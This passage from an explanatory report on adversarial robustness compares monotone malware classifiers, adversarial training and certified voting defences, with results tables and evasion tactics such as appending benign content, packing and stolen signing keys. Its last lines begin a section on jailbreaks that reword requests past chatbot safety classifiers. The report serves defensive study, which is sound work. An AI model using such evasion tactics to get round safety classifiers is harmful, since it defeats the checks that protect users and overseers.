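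If L(δ) has no negative outputs for any change that the attacker can make, the detector is robust. An attacker who turns P into P′ with a series of edits causes changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and since L is linear,

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … ≥ 0.

The monotone network then gives P′ at least as high a score as P. However, the proof requires a finite list of possible changes, all known during training. Proportions don't fit this assumption well, because how an addition changes them depends on the rest of the program. Attackers may also use edits that the examples don't include. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as only empirically robust, and some attacks succeeded against it in their tests.

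### Checking a trained network

An operator could instead train a network without constraints and check afterwards whether it is monotone. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that this check is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result Wurm's earlier paper had already established in a more general form. Anyone given two inputs that violate monotonicity can confirm the violation quickly, but no efficient method can rule out such a pair for every network unless P equals NP.

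The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Given a formula with yes/no variables, Wurm builds a ReLU network ĝ whose output is always 0 if no assignment of the variables satisfies the formula. If some assignment does, the output reaches 1 for at least one input. Wurm then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and defines

M(z, t) = max(0, ĝ(z) − t).

If the formula has no solution, M is 0 everywhere and therefore monotone in t. If it has a solution, some input z has ĝ(z) = 1, and raising t from 0 to 1 at z lowers the output from 1 to 0, so M is not monotone. An efficient check for monotonicity would therefore efficiently determine whether the formula has a solution.

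This result concerns the worst case, and Wurm notes that existing software for certifying robustness can also check monotonicity. Still, Wurm considers it reasonable to avoid the problem by choosing a design that is monotone by construction. Confirming that a network has no negative weights takes a single pass through them. Passing this test is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, and MalSets would fail it because φ may contain negative weights. For MalSets, an operator only has to check the weights of the last layer, because the maximum already guarantees monotonicity up to that point.

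## What does monotonicity cost, and which attacks does it leave open?

A monotone classifier cannot use evidence that a program is benign if attackers can add that evidence, so it usually catches less malware than an ordinary classifier at the same false positive rate. Incer and colleagues measured the loss on 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. To imitate real use, they picked five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date and tested on the next 40,000. On average the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware and the ordinary one 74.6%, both at a false positive rate of about 1%. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014.

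In this comparison, the monotone classifier also used only about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. Incer and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary classifier trained on the smaller feature set, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from the monotonicity constraint and how much from the missing features.

Both classifiers needed regular retraining. Of the versions trained in March 2013, the monotone one detected only 44% of malware in June 2014 and the ordinary one 47%. Their false positive rates had risen to about 4%.

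The loss is worth accepting only if enough malware authors attack the classifier. Incer and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a classifier with the same features, which had to change only five features on average. If a share a of malware uses such an attack and always evades the ordinary classifier, that classifier detects 74.6% × (1 − a) of malware, which is less than the monotonic classifier's 61.9% once a exceeds 17%.

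Fleshman and colleagues made similar comparisons for classifiers with non-negative weights. They tested MalConv and a simpler model that looks for short byte sequences, as well as spam filters trained on two public collections of email. The attacker had white-box access and could only add content.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
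|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary classifiers were easy to evade. Adding 41 byte sequences got every malicious file past the second model, and evading the two spam filters took only seven and four added words. The few files that evaded the non-negative MalConv did so because of the padding problem described earlier. Adding random bytes worked just as well for those files, which confirms that the added length was the cause.

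Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy suits security products because it comes mostly from missed malware rather than false alarms. Their malware results support this. The non-negative MalConv missed 11.2% of malware, up from 2.8%, while the share of its alarms that were correct hardly changed. By contrast, the non-negative version of the 2006 spam filter blocked roughly 15% of legitimate mail, more than most mail services could accept, assuming the test messages contained the same proportion of spam as the whole collection.

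### Running both kinds of model

An operator can use both kinds of classifier together. Incer and colleagues also tested a combined classifier that flags a program if either the monotone or the ordinary one flags it. Additions can't clear a program that the monotone classifier has flagged, even if they lower the ordinary classifier's score.

The two halves' false positives add up, except where both flag the same benign program, so each half needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. In one test, the monotone half detected 56% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.56%, and the ordinary half detected 69% at 0.79%. Together they detected 73% at 1.1%, about as much as an ordinary classifier alone. The monotone half still detects the same 56% no matter how many of the permitted changes an attacker makes. Only the ordinary half catches the remaining 17%, so attackers may be able to modify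 that malware to evade detection.

Averaged over all five dates, a combined classifier with a false positive rate of about 1% detected 75% of all malware, and its monotone half alone detected 56%. Compared with a purely monotone classifier, the combination has 6 percentage points less guaranteed detection but detects 13 points more when nobody attacks. Under the same assumptions as before, the combination catches more malware than the monotone classifier as long as less than about 70% of malware uses an additive attack.

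Fleshman and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which the non-negative model takes over from the ordinary one only when there are signs of an attack. They propose using the non-negative model's confidence as the signal, since it was much lower during attacks. They didn't test this arrangement, and an attacker who knew about the switch could try to avoid triggering it.

Microsoft added monotone models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing the work by Incer and colleagues. The first were linear classifiers that ignored all benign features. They ran alongside the ordinary models, and Microsoft had three monotone models in use when it described the system. As expected, the monotone models detected less malware overall than the ordinary models, but they caught some malware that the ordinary models missed because it contained benign features. One of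 them was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

The figure suggests that a monotone model can add useful detections to a large commercial system. But Microsoft gives no detection or false positive rates, so the figure can't be compared with the losses researchers measured. It also counts devices, not distinct malicious programs, and doesn't show how many of the programs contained benign features added to evade detection.

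Microsoft's system also differs from Incer and colleagues' combination in that it feeds the models' outputs into another learned classifier, instead of flagging a file whenever one model does. Unless that classifier flags every file that a monotone model flags, an attacker may still be able to lower the final score with additions that mislead the ordinary models.

### Monotone models on unsuitable features

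Gimenez and colleagues tested what happens when the features aren't monotone. They trained several models on their 40 hand-picked features and on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs. The test set contained 55,000 malicious programs from families absent from training.

They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 50%. To measure robustness, they took 200 malicious programs that each model detected, ran eight attacks on them, and counted how many the model still detected whichever attack was used.

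| Model | AUC, hand-picked | Robustness, hand-picked | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

On the hand-picked features, no attack evaded the monotone models, but they were much less accurate than the ordinary ones. On EMBER, the monotone models lost accuracy and were also somewhat easier to evade.

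The guarantee fails on EMBER because some of its features are proportions, which additions can lower. For a linear classifier, the constraint may not even rule out benign evidence. Suppose a classifier gives weight w_j to the share p_j of each byte value in a program's text. The shares sum to 1, so adding a constant c to every weight gives

Σ (w_j + c) p_j = Σ w_j p_j + c.

If a linear classifier's features are byte shares that sum to 1, adding a constant c to every weight raises every program's score by c. Raising the threshold by c as well leaves every decision unchanged, and a large enough c makes every weight non-negative. Any such classifier can therefore satisfy the monotonicity constraint and still make the same decisions. An attacker can still evade it by adding bytes typical of benign programs, which reduces the shares of the other bytes.

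This explains why the monotone models had no guarantee, but not why the monotone network did worse than the ordinary one. The monotone network may have relied more heavily on the proportions because the constraint kept it from using other benign evidence, but Gimenez and colleagues didn't test this. For the boosted trees, the difference was only three programs out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

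Further tests support the view that the features were the problem. Gimenez and colleagues removed every EMBER feature whose value decreased in any of 1,033 example attacks. No attack then got past the monotone trees, which had an AUC of 86.7%. ERDALT, which learns feature combinations that don't decrease in the example attacks, had a higher AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%. Removing its monotone constraint lowered robustness to 91.0%, and removing the learned combinations lowered it to 71.5%.

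The attacks were fairly weak, however, because they used only the detectors' outputs and were limited to 60 seconds each per program. They never evaded the ordinary network on the hand-picked features or the ordinary boosted trees without the fragile EMBER features. Those trees had an AUC of 93.8%, seven points above the monotone ones. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a detector with a proven guarantee from one that a stronger attack would evade. The example attacks also came from the same software package as the test attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the selected features would hold up against other methods.

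### How much does MalSets lose?

Herzog and colleagues trained their monotone Android detector, MalSets, on apps from 2021 and then updated it each month with 400 newly labelled apps. They tested it over 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024, on the same collection of apps that *REPLICANT* used.

The table compares F1 scores, without any attack, for five designs with and without a monotone constraint. The first four used a fixed list of 10,000 features.

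| Design | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network by Grosse and colleagues | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design, fixed feature list | 42.9 | 35.0 |
| MalSets design, any feature | 48.1 | 38.4 |

MalSets scored 38.4, far above the earlier monotone designs and above all but two of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, TIF (39.6) and DRMD (43.6). Herzog and colleagues describe this as state-of-the-art performance, but the monotonicity constraint still lowered the score by 9.7 points, or 20% of what the same design achieved without it. The older monotone designs lost between 23% and 65% of their unconstrained scores. MalSets does well mostly because its underlying design is better, and monotonicity removes much of that improvement.

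Part of the improvement comes from reading more features. The fixed list covered only 28% of the features in a typical app in the training year. For 32% of the malware, some benign app had all the same features on the list, so a monotone detector couldn't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app, as with the toy ransomware and the backup manager. That share fell to 14% with a list of 100,000 features and to 3% with all features. The MalSets design reached an F1 score of 38.6 with the 100,000-feature list, so it didn't need every feature for that score, but reading them all made its confidence estimates more reliable.

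Besides the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, Herzog and colleagues tried four weaker attacks with the same limit on added code. The weakest attacker chose pieces of code at random without knowing which features the detector used. The other three chose among pieces that would change those features, and two of them also used the detector's scores. The attacks' average success rates against the detectors without monotone constraints ranged from 61% to 96%. None of the attacks got a detected app past MalSets or the other fully monotone detectors.

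In a further test, the attacker modified all the malware from January 2022 onward, and the modified apps entered the monthly training data. MalSets kept its score of 38.4 because no addition could help the attacker. The same design without the constraint fell from 48.1 to 36.7 when the attacker stopped just past the threshold, and to 30.3 when the attacker continued until the app looked so clearly benign that the system was unlikely to select it for labelling. Under the same two attacks, DRMD fell from 43.6 to 32.3 and 34.1 respectively.

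MalSets did best when all malware authors attacked, but it beat the unconstrained design by only 1.7 points against the first attacker, because retraining on the modified apps had already made the unconstrained design much harder to evade. An operator who expects few attacks would catch more malware without the monotonicity constraint.

The attacker in these tests could only add features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removing or disguising features is feasible, but they exclude such attacks. They also exclude poisoning, in which an attacker could, for example, add malicious features to benign apps in the hope that the detector learns to treat those features as harmless.

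### Attacks that do more than add

If the attacker lowers even one feature, the proof of robustness no longer applies, although the detector may still flag the program. For example, the monotone toy detector flags malware whose only listed feature is a start-up entry. If the attacker removes that entry and launches the malware another way, the score falls from 2 to 0 and the malware passes.

Some features are harder to remove than others. Incer and colleagues point out that ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so its author can't drop those operations. By contrast, malware can contact a different network address or use a different name for the marker that stops it from infecting the same computer twice. Incer and colleagues left out such features because attackers can replace one value with another.

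Even MalSets is vulnerable to substitution. When an attacker renames part of an app, a new name replaces the old one. The text encoder can process the new name, but nothing guarantees that it will contribute as much to the score as the old one did. Scano and colleagues' catalogue of Android app edits includes some that hide features in similar ways.

Packing can remove many features at once, because it hides most of the original contents from a detector that only reads the file. The detector may find signs of the packer instead. According to *Machine learning evasion contest*, by the antivirus tester MRG Effitas, most learned detectors don't unpack files and tend to treat packers as either suspicious or benign. Treating them as suspicious causes false alarms. When MRG Effitas packed the Windows calculator with three common tools, each version triggered at least one learned detector.

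Incer and colleagues' detector is less exposed because many of its features come from running the program in a sandbox, where packed malware unpacks itself. But Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can check whether it is running in one. If it detects the sandbox and stays inactive, the sandbox records none of its harmful behaviour, and many features fall to zero.

Adding content to a file can also remove evidence from the detector's input. MalConv reads only about the first 2.1 million bytes of a file, so an attacker who puts enough harmless content before the malicious code can push that code past the limit. The attacker has only added bytes to the file, but this replaces malicious bytes with harmless ones in the detector's input.

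A monotone detector can't find malicious code that isn't in the file it examines. In *Shallow Security*, Oliveira, Grégio and colleagues (2019) describe a version of their attack in which a harmless-looking program downloads the malware after it starts. They built such programs for a contest but didn't submit them, because the organisers' sandbox had no network connection.

### When attackers can obtain a trusted signature

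The guarantee also depends on correct assumptions about what attackers can't change. Incer and colleagues assume that malware authors can't get a trusted signature, but Microsoft lists several malware families that carried one, including the ransomware LockerGoga. In many cases, attackers had posed as legitimate businesses to obtain certificates.

Incer and colleagues' list includes only established signers, which offers some protection because a certificate under a new name wouldn't count. The protection fails if an attacker steals a listed company's signing key or inserts malicious code into its software before the company signs it. In the earlier toy example, a signature made with a stolen key would lower the disguised ransomware's score from 9 to 5, below the threshold of 6.

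Microsoft avoids the problem in its monotone models by ignoring signatures, but these models lose a useful way to recognise legitimate software. This is one reason to run them beside ordinary models that can use signatures.

The trees in Incer and colleagues' classifier split most often on a reputation score from the security company Symantec, which depends on how many users have run a program, and second most often on whether the program uses a packer. Incer and colleagues also assume that attackers can't easily gain a good reputation and won't want to stop using a packer. An attacker who finds it worthwhile to do either can lower one of the features the classifier uses most.

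### The non-negative network in the 2019 contest

A detector with non-negative weights can also fail against simple additions if its design is faulty. In 2019 the security company Endgame and MRG Effitas held a forerunner of the 2020 Microsoft and CUJO AI contest. As in the later contest, entrants had to get 50 working malicious files past three detectors. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes the detectors as MalConv, a version of MalConv with non-negative weights, and boosted trees that used EMBER features. All three were public, so entrants had white-box access.

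About 70 people registered, and 11 evaded at least one detector. The winner, William Fleshman, was lead author on the work that had proposed non-negative weights for MalConv. He got all 50 files past all three detectors, including the non-negative one. Another entrant did the same a few hours later.

Oliveira and colleagues, who came second, also evaded all three detectors. They found that appending random data had little effect on the non-negative network, but appending more than 10,000 text strings from benign programs significantly affected all three. Their final method hid the malware inside a new program and appended data from benign files. In one example, the non-negative network classified the original file as malicious with 75% confidence and the modified one as benign with 99% confidence.

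Appended text should have been able to lower a monotone detector's score only by replacing padding, and random data would have replaced the padding just as well. The network was therefore almost certainly not monotone, despite its non-negative weights. MRG Effitas doesn't explain why in its account of the contest.

The most likely cause is the network's output layer. Oliveira and colleagues say that MalConv had a softmax output, which computes separate scores for "malicious" and "benign" and turns them into probabilities. They and Elastic both say that the non-negative version had an identical structure. If h is the list of inputs to the last layer, and u and v are the weights for the two scores, the probability that a file is malicious is

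P(malicious) = exp(u·h) / (exp(u·h) + exp(v·h)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − v)·h)).

The result depends on the difference u − v, which can be negative even if u and v are not. For instance, the original toy detector's weight of −3 for a help file can be written as 0 − 3, with a weight of 0 for "malicious" and 3 for "benign". The constraint then doesn't stop the attacker from adding benign evidence. Fleshman and colleagues had already warned about this in 2018, citing a proof that any non-negative network with a softmax output has an equivalent without the constraint. Their malware detectors had a single output, which avoids the problem.

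A later version of MalConv, whose developers include Fleshman and the contest organiser Hyrum Anderson, contained a similar error. In notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the developers tell users not to use its non-negative training option because it allows a softmax output, which they call "technically incorrect". The notes make this explanation more plausible but don't confirm it, because they don't mention the contest.

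The contest network was also inaccurate. Oliveira and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 88% of the programs in a clean Windows installation, compared with 71% for the ordinary MalConv and none for the boosted trees. In a separate test on 300 malware samples, it flagged only about 55%. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how well a correctly built monotone detector would perform.

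## How do other defences compare with monotonicity?

A monotone classifier withstands any number of additions, but it may fail if an attacker lowers even one feature. Other defences limit how much each change can help the attacker, train the classifier on examples of attacks, or take a vote over altered copies of a file. They often lose less accuracy, and some also protect against deletions. But many have no proof of robustness, and the proofs that exist usually cover only up to a fixed number of changes.

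### Spreading the weights

The fewest changes are needed when a few features have very large weights. Demontis and colleagues therefore hardened Drebin by limiting every weight. Their version, Sec-SVM, trains in the same way as Drebin but under the condition

w_lb ≤ w_j ≤ w_ub for every feature j,

where w_lb is negative and w_ub is positive. If no weight is larger than w_max in either direction, changing one yes/no feature lowers the score by at most w_max. Lowering the score by m therefore takes at least

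m / w_max

changes. In the toy example, the ransomware's score has to fall by more than 3. Two changes can achieve this when weights go up to 3, but the attacker would need at least seven if no weight exceeded 0.5. A detector with such small weights also needs many more features, or malware would never reach the threshold.

Demontis and colleagues trained both detectors on 30,000 apps and 10,000 features. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in Drebin and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. At a false positive rate of 1%, a white-box attacker cut Drebin's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app, but needed 15 changes to do the same to Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than Drebin, although the gap was much larger in the later test by Pierazzi and colleagues.

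Sec-SVM makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. When an attacker copied enough features from benign apps, the malware's features were distributed almost exactly like those of benign apps. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning algorithm could then separate malware from benign apps, and they blame the choice of features.

If the lower limit w_lb were zero, Sec-SVM would be monotone. In practice, tuning brought it closer to this by allowing larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of benign apps. Attacks on Sec-SVM therefore tended to remove features, while attacks on Drebin mostly added them.

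### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds modified malware to the training data, labelled as malicious. Formally, it looks for the model parameters θ that

minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over the training examples,

where y is the correct label of x and L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The maximum runs over every change δ that the attacker may make. So the inner problem is the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and the outer problem is the operator's search for a classifier that does well even then. In practice, the operator attacks the current classifier, trains on the results and repeats.

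This defence gives no guarantee, because the search may miss the most damaging change and real attackers may use changes the search didn't cover. The defence also can't separate inputs that look identical to the classifier, such as the disguised ransomware and the backup manager in the toy example.

Working malware is also slow to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 45 seconds per example for an attack that edits Windows programs and tests them in a sandbox, compared with 0.002 seconds for a gradient search in feature space. Training on feature vectors would therefore save a lot of time if it also protected against attacks on working files.

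Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, record a file's structural paths, the chains of references that lead to each object. The other two are versions of PDFrate, which uses content and metadata. One version uses numerical values and the other records only whether each value is zero.

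The researchers hardened the detectors in several ways and then attacked them with Xu and colleagues' genetic search. For each detector, the table shows how many of 100 malicious files the attack failed to get past it.

| Detector | Not hardened | Trained on working files | Trained on feature vectors | Trained on feature vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
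| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFrate, numerical | 2 | 96 | 100 | Not tested |
| PDFrate, yes/no | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 |

Training on feature vectors was enough for PDFrate but left large gaps in the two structural detectors. Tong and colleagues attribute the gaps to feature-space attacks that ignore what malware needs in order to work. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function, such as the path to a script that runs when the file opens. SL2013 has only eight conserved features out of 6,087. In the last column of the table, the training attack had to leave these features alone. It looked for the vector x that would

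minimise f(x) + λ ‖x − x_M‖², with x_i = x_M,i for every conserved feature i,

where x_M is the original malware's vector and λ sets the cost of changes.

Holding the conserved features fixed also reduced the loss of accuracy. Plain feature-space training had made the detectors miss more unmodified malware at low false positive rates, probably because the training attack removed evidence that real malware has to keep, so the detectors learned to rely on it less.

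Conserved features aren't enough on their own, because many benign files have them too. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features stopped every attack by the genetic search, but it missed 11% of unmodified malware at a false positive rate of 4%. A monotone detector restricted to features that attackers can't remove has the same problem.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

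Detectors trained on one kind of attack often failed against another. Tong and colleagues also used MalGAN, a neural network that tries to evade detection by only adding features. It generates feature vectors rather than actual PDF files. In most tests, MalGAN evaded the detectors trained on the genetic search 100% of the time, even though that search could add, delete and swap content. It never evaded the detectors trained with conserved features fixed. A monotone detector would have withstood all of MalGAN's additions without training on any attack. The hardened Android detectors in *REPLICANT* also became less robust when the attacker could add code that was missing from the training attacks.

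Another attack replaced the names of important PDF entries with equivalent codes, so PDFrate's feature mapping no longer recognised them. This hid the conserved features, and a detector that used only those features caught none of the modified files. The full yes/no version of PDFrate, trained with those features fixed, still caught 98%. A monotone detector would have had no guarantee against this attack, because the attack hides features, but it might also have caught the files using other evidence.

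Dyrmishi and colleagues compared training classifiers on low-compute attacks with training them on realistic attacks in three fields. For text, the low-compute attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the low-compute attack was a gradient search and the realistic one also obeyed rules about valid traffic. For Windows malware, the realistic attack edited working programs. The table shows accuracy against the realistic attack on one data set from each field.

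| Task | No hardening | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on examples from the low-compute attack gave full protection for botnet traffic, some for text and almost none for Windows malware. Using four times as many of these examples didn't help with the malware, and neither did a search limited by known rules about Windows files, which left accuracy at 75.8%.

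Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the changes. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks change a feature vector in the same direction and 0 when the directions are perpendicular. The low-compute attacks and the realistic attacks had an average similarity of at least 0.88 for text and botnet traffic, but only 0.39 for Windows malware. In one botnet data set, both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port.

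The researchers measured the size of each change by dividing the distance the attack moved an example by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified benign example. This ratio averaged 42 for the edited Windows programs and 0.02 for the examples that took little compute to generate, so training on the latter covered only a tiny region around the original malware.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tong and colleagues, whose feature-space training helped against malware, but the two experiments used different attacks for training. Tong and colleagues searched until no single change could improve the search's objective, and they repeated the search each time they retrained the detector. In the Windows experiment, the examples that took little compute to generate stayed close to the originals, and the gradient search ran on a separate neural network because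 the detector was a random forest. The weaker result may therefore come from the use of low-compute attacks rather than from anything particular to Windows malware.

### Voting after random deletions

Certified robustness relies on a proof rather than on tests against example attacks. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. The method makes many copies of each file, deleting each byte independently with probability p, and flags the file if MalConv classifies enough of the copies as malicious.

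Let μ be the share of copies of the original file that the network calls malicious, and let the attacker replace r bytes. With probability pʳ, all the replaced bytes happen to be among those deleted. The thinned copy is then exactly what the original file would have produced, so the attack has no effect on it. At worst, the attacker changes the answer for all the other copies, which make up a share of 1 − pʳ. The share of malicious votes is therefore still at least

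μ − (1 − pʳ) = μ − 1 + pʳ.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. If half the votes are enough to flag the file, the certificate holds as long as this bound is at least one half.

As r grows, pʳ shrinks towards zero, so the certificate can cover only a limited number of bytes. With p = 99.5%, it covers at most 138 bytes, even when every copy of the original looks malicious. If the attacker only inserts bytes, the bound is μpʳ, because deleting all the inserted bytes leaves an ordinary random copy of the original. This bound is better when μ is below 1, but when the vote is unanimous it still falls to about one half at 138 bytes.

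In the experiments, the median certificate at p = 99.5% covered 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. Accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes extended the median to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. Requiring fewer malicious votes to flag a file raised the median for malware to as much as 582 bytes at p = 99.5% without reducing accuracy, but it weakens the certificates for benign files. All these certificates hold only with high probability, because Huang and colleagues estimate μ from a sample of copies.

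A certificate of a few hundred bytes is small when an attacker can append thousands. But an attack that exceeds the certified number of edits won't necessarily succeed. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them had their lowest success rate against random deletion.

### Splitting a file into chunks

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, obtain much larger certificates by splitting the file into chunks. A network classifies each chunk separately, and the detector flags the file if at least half the chunks look malicious. A block of p inserted bytes can affect at most

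Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where z is the chunk size and the brackets mean rounding up. To keep an insertion from shifting everything after it, the detector first pads each section of the file to a whole number of chunks.

If n_m chunks look malicious and n_b look benign, the file is certified against the insertion when

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ.

An attacker who overwrites existing content can turn a malicious vote into a benign one. This changes the difference between the vote counts by two, so the certificate then requires a margin of 2Δ. Unlike the certificate from random deletion, this one holds with certainty, because the detector can classify every chunk.

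For example, a file split into 100 chunks of 512 bytes might have 90 malicious votes and 10 benign ones. The margin of 80 covers one inserted block of up to 40,448 bytes, about 79% of the file's size. But even a one-byte insertion counts as two chunks, so the certificate covers at most 40 separate insertions, however small.

The table shows the share of test files that a version of MalConv with 512-byte chunks both classified correctly and certified. Without any attack, this version's accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary network.

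| Size of change, relative to the file | Inserted content | Overwritten content |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 93.7% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 85.6% | 0% |
| 90% | 43.1% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Certification against insertions fails once the attacker can double the file's size, because the new chunks can then outvote the old ones even if all the old ones look malicious. Overwriting half the file has the same effect. This limit matters in practice because malware authors can often easily double the size of a small program.

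The limit comes from the majority vote, which depends on the proportion of malicious chunks. A detector could instead flag every file with at least ten malicious chunks. Insertions that left the existing chunks intact would never lower this count, so the detector would be monotone and withstand any number of them. But large benign files have more chunks that the network might misclassify, so this rule would probably cause more false alarms.

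Gibert and colleagues also compared the two kinds of voting against an attacker who optimised 10,000 bytes at the end of each file and in unused gaps between sections. With MalConv as the underlying network, the detection rate fell from 97.8% to 73.8% for random deletion, but only from 96.8% to 95.8% for chunk voting.

They left a monotone network out of the comparison because they couldn't reproduce the results of Fleshman and colleagues and found no public code or weights. They report that the non-negative network in the 2019 contest was faulty because it had a softmax output. This supports the explanation that its output layer let benign text lower the score.

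In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply voting to features instead of bytes. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features of a Windows program into groups of about 50. They then make 50 copies of the features, and in each copy they set a random fifth of the groups to zero and add noise to some of the remaining features. A set of boosted trees classifies each copy, and the size of the majority determines how much change the certificate covers.

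The method targets metamorphic engines, which are tools that rewrite a program's instructions without changing what it does. Monotonicity gives no guarantee against such rewriting because it can lower feature values. But the certificate by Giri and colleagues only covers changes up to a set limit, measured in the feature vector rather than in the file. EMBER includes byte histograms and other features that depend on the whole file, so even one edit may change features in several groups. An operator would have to work out which edits stay within the certified limit.

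### Making known attacks look like additions

Voting limits the number of changes and leaves the features as they are. ERDALT, by Gimenez and colleagues, instead puts a learned linear layer in front of a monotone network so that known attacks look like additions.

Training also encourages each of the layer's outputs to depend mainly on one original feature, so that the layer combines features only where this helps.

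Gimenez and colleagues compared ERDALT with adversarial training and with removing every feature whose value decreased in an example attack. All the methods used the same 1,033 example attacks and started from EMBER features. Robustness is again the share of detected malware that stayed detected under each of the eight test attacks.

| Defence | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
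| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Feature removal | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature removal | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

ERDALT was considerably more accurate than the monotone trees, partly because it could use combinations of byte and string features that feature removal discarded. But a random forest with the fragile features removed was more accurate and more robust than ERDALT, and adversarial training gave higher accuracy with about the same robustness. Adding adversarial training to ERDALT stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the AUC by 7.5 percentage points.

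The test attacks are weak, which favours defences without a guarantee. When its conditions hold, ERDALT's proof covers any number of known changes, and neither adversarial training nor the ordinary random forest offers this. The advantage would appear only against a stronger attacker who used only the known changes.

### Combining several guarantees

Certificates based on voting are local, and each covers only changes to one particular file. Monotonicity is global, so it holds for every possible input and the operator can establish it once, before using the detector. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) extends this approach to other properties. Huang and colleagues give monotonicity and stability as examples of such properties, and note that the resulting robustness depends on hand-designed features.

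Stability limits how much one feature can affect the score. A classifier is stable in feature j if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c

whenever x and x′ differ only in that feature. A linear classifier with limited weights, such as Sec-SVM, has this property for every yes/no feature, with c equal to w_max.

Stability can prevent some of the attacks that monotonicity does not. If a classifier is monotone in all its features and stable in feature j, an attacker who lowers feature j and raises any number of others can reduce the score by at most the stability bound, c. Malware that scored at least c above the threshold therefore stays flagged.

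In the monotone toy detector, the start-up entry has a weight of 2, so removing it lowers the score by at most 2. The ransomware scores 5, which is 3 above the threshold, so the detector still flags it if its author removes the start-up entry and adds a help file and a printing library. A smaller limit on that weight would protect the detection of programs with other evidence against them, but the detector would then miss malware whose only suspicious feature is the start-up entry, even if its author didn't try to evade detection.

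The operator also has to decide which features need which property, and an expert's first choice may be incomplete. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the JavaScript features an expert would naturally pick, SL2013 withstood every attack by the genetic search, but Hidost withstood only 53%. When they fixed the full set of conserved features, which they found with an automated procedure, Hidost also withstood every attack.

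## How well do classifiers that screen AI content withstand modified inputs?

The defences described so far protect detectors that read files, but chatbot operators have to screen ordinary language. Someone who wants an answer that a safety classifier would block can reword the request until it passes. Researchers call a successful wording a jailbreak. The best safety classifiers now make jailbreaks slow and difficult to find, but determined experts still find some.

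### What each kind of classifier reads

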